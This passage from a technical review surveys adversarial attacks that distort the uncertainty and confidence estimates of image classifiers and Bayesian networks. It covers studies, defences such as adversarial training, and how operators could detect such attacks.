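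These changes are so small that ordinary image files could not store many of them. A file with 256 brightness levels has steps of about 0.004, so rounding would erase a change of 0.0005. The figures therefore apply to an attacker who can pass unrounded numbers to the network. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested a weaker attacker, who sees only the predicted labels and works from substitute networks. This attacker made changes of up to 0.05, which would mostly survive rounding. For the ensemble of five, the average error rate among accepted images rose from 6.4% to 29.1% with substitutes of other architectures, and to 38.1% with substitutes of the same architecture.

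The attacker doesn't need to know which score the detector uses. Attacking the confidence of a single pass without dropout did more damage to a dropout-variance detector than attacking the variance did. The same was true of a network trained with its own reject option. Its error rate on accepted CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.67% to 8.29% when the attack targeted ordinary confidence, and to 7.72% when it targeted the part of the network that decides whether to reject.

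However, the attacker needs to know which predictions are correct. They could use a second accurate model to make a good guess. An attacker who wants to harm the lender could instead raise confidence in every approval, whether or not it is correct.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied the same kind of attack as a threat to calibration. They show that if a classifier with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$, an attacker can raise its expected calibration error to at most $1 - q/K$ without changing any predicted labels. For 100 classes and an accuracy of 80%, this bound is 99.2%. One of their four attacks gives each input a random confidence instead of an extreme one. It does less damage but is harder to notice because the confidences look more natural.

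### Making uncertain images look certain

Ledda and colleagues tested only the overconfidence attack, but on a wider range of uncertainty estimates. They attacked networks trained with dropout, networks given dropout only after training, ensembles of five networks, and a deterministic network that measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class. For the dropout networks and ensembles, they compared several attack objectives on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Strengthening the class the network already predicted worked better overall than minimising the variance directly, and neither reduced accuracy.

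Leaving the label alone also made the attacker's task easier, because the image did not have to cross the decision boundary, where uncertainty peaks.

At the largest limit, the variance fell to about $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout and $10^{-6}$ for ensembles. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust of the methods and dropout the most. Galil and El-Yaniv's results seem to conflict with this, but their comparison was mainly between ensembles and single networks, while Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with networks that had dropout after every layer. A very low variance matters to a detector only if harmless images have a higher variance.

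A second experiment addressed that question by mixing 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates separated the two sets adequately. As the attack on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, the methods began to reject familiar images first, as they had in a similar test by Feng and colleagues. Even small changes worsened the deterministic network's estimates, but larger changes did not defeat it completely.

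Ledda and colleagues also attacked a segmentation network and showed the results for two photographs. Reducing the variance directly left the edges of objects uncertain. The most effective attack on uncertainty pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background. It removed the uncertainty almost everywhere, but it also changed the labels, so the object disappeared from the prediction.

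### Reshaping a Bayesian prediction

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) generalises the attacker's target to the predictive distribution, the probabilities a Bayesian model gives to all possible answers after averaging over its weights. An attacker can try to change one quantity computed from this distribution, such as the mean or the entropy, or can choose a whole distribution and bring the model's prediction as close to it as the distance limit allows.

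Linear regression shows when an attacker can raise the uncertainty. With a known noise level $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction for an input $x$ is

$$x^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x + \sigma^2$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of training data. The attacker can increase only the first term, which is the epistemic part. With 1,000 training examples and two unrelated input variables, that term was so small that the attack failed. It succeeded with only ten examples, and also with 1,000 when the two variables were almost perfectly correlated, because the data then said little about some directions. A classifier gets less protection from extra data. Its aleatoric uncertainty does depend on the input, so an attacker can raise the entropy by moving an image towards a boundary between classes.

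Arce and colleagues tested this on a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten units each. The task was to tell digits from the letters A to J in notMNIST, a set of images in the same format. Without an attack, the network's predictive entropy was low for digits and high for letters. With an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, the attack raised the entropy of the digits so much that the network became nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but doing so at the same limit still removed most of the difference in entropy between the two sets. When the researchers attacked both sets and kept only the images with the lowest entropy, accuracy dropped sharply whatever share they kept.

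For this network, causing false alarms was easier than hiding unfamiliar images. Targeting a whole distribution raised the entropy of the digits even more than targeting entropy alone, and worked about equally well on the letters. Arce and colleagues also applied the attack to a deep ensemble, with almost no changes, because it requires only a sample of predictions. They plot the resulting entropies but give no numbers, so it remains unclear whether ensembles resist the attack better.

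Secrecy about the model helped in some cases. In the simple regression task, an attacker with different training data and wrong assumptions about the prior never raised the uncertainty. When a Bayesian network was used to predict wine quality, an attacker who had the data but not the architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything.

### Defending the uncertainty estimate

The most direct defence is to limit how fast the score can change. If moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the score by at most $Ld$, an attacker who can move the input by at most $\epsilon$ can change the score by at most $L\epsilon$. A harmless image that scores below $\tau - L\epsilon$ therefore cannot be made to trigger a false alarm. Obadinma and colleagues mention related guarantees. Those from Kumar and colleagues (2020) cover the confidence of classifiers that average over noisy copies of an input,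 and those from Emde and colleagues (2023) cover the calibration error.

But a limit of this kind also makes the detector miss every adversarial version of an image within $\epsilon$, because no change that small can push the image's score above the threshold. Gal and Smith's theorem instead requires uncertainty to rise quickly outside a small region around each known image. The conflict disappears only if the attacker cannot change the label within $\epsilon$, because there is then nothing to detect.

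This is a reason to expect adversarial training to help. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measure how far an attacker can move a score $U$ in either direction by the interval

$$\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} U(x+\delta),\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} U(x+\delta)\Big]$$

They report that adversarial training narrows this interval without a specific defence, based on theory and on tests of publicly available robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of a single network's predictions, so the result does not cover measures based on disagreement.

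Galil and El-Yaniv had concluded that adversarial training gave no significant protection. In their own figures, though, it halved the average error rate among accepted images under small changes, from 29.2% to 14.5%, but gave no protection at the larger limit. The two studies are compatible if adversarial training protects the uncertainty only against changes up to a certain size.

To defend against attacks on uncertainty, Obadinma and colleagues trained classifiers on inputs altered to produce too much or too little confidence. They also proposed a correction, applied after training, that moves low confidences into a higher, narrower range. They found significant limitations in all the defences they tested, including these two. The correction appears to preserve the order of the confidences. If so, it could not help a detector that uses only that order.

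*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, by the three researchers who ran the MNIST and notMNIST experiment, trains a Bayesian network on images altered by a random mixture of attacks. The table gives results on MNIST with an $L_2$ limit of 2. A lower log loss is better.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under an entropy-raising attack | Log loss, clean | Log loss under PGD | Log loss under the entropy-raising attack |
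|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 6% | 89% | 0.12 | 16.33 | 0.41 |
| Mixture of attacks | 70% | 94% | 0.22 | 2.88 | 0.43 |

Under PGD, the defence greatly improved both accuracy and log loss. Under the entropy-raising attack, the undefended network kept most of its labels, and its log loss was no worse than the defended network's. The defence looked better in a selection test, where the attacker raised the entropy of digits and lowered that of clothing images, and the network rejected the most uncertain half of the images. The mixture was one of the two best defences in this test at every attack strength.

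Two further studies are only indirect evidence, because their attacks aimed to change the label, not the uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that attacks lowered CLIP's entropy on most of 16 datasets. Adversarial training that also controlled the amount of evidence behind a prediction reduced this effect. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), the uncertainty of an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network separated its wrong predictions from its correct ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.868 on clean images and 0.777 under a 100-step PGD attack.

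### How an operator would notice

The clearest sign of an underconfidence attack is a rise in alarms on inputs that reviewers later find to be correctly classified. The operator should count these alarms per thousand inputs, not as a share of all alarms. When real attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are already false, so that share can barely rise. A detector that receives 10,000 harmless inputs a day and has a false positive rate of 1% will normally raise about 100 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the alarms are independent. Fifty extra alarms would stand out, but ten would not, unless they came from one sender.

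A change of camera or season can also raise the number of flagged images. Taking the photograph again may help distinguish ordinary causes like these from an attack, since poor lighting will still be there but a change made to the image file will not. Raising the threshold to reduce the workload is risky because it lets more real attacks through, which may be what the attacker wants.

An overconfidence attack produces no alarms, so reviewing alarms cannot reveal it. To find it, the operator has to check a random sample of accepted inputs and compare accuracy at different levels of confidence. Checking a few dozen of EfficientNet-B0's most confident predictions would have revealed the attack on that model, while measuring its overall accuracy would not.

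This check also matters when the operator doesn't trust the model's supplier. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that a model's owner can build a network that reports low confidence on chosen inputs but still labels them correctly. The owner could cite the low confidence to justify turning certain people away, and an audit of accuracy alone wouldn't detect this.
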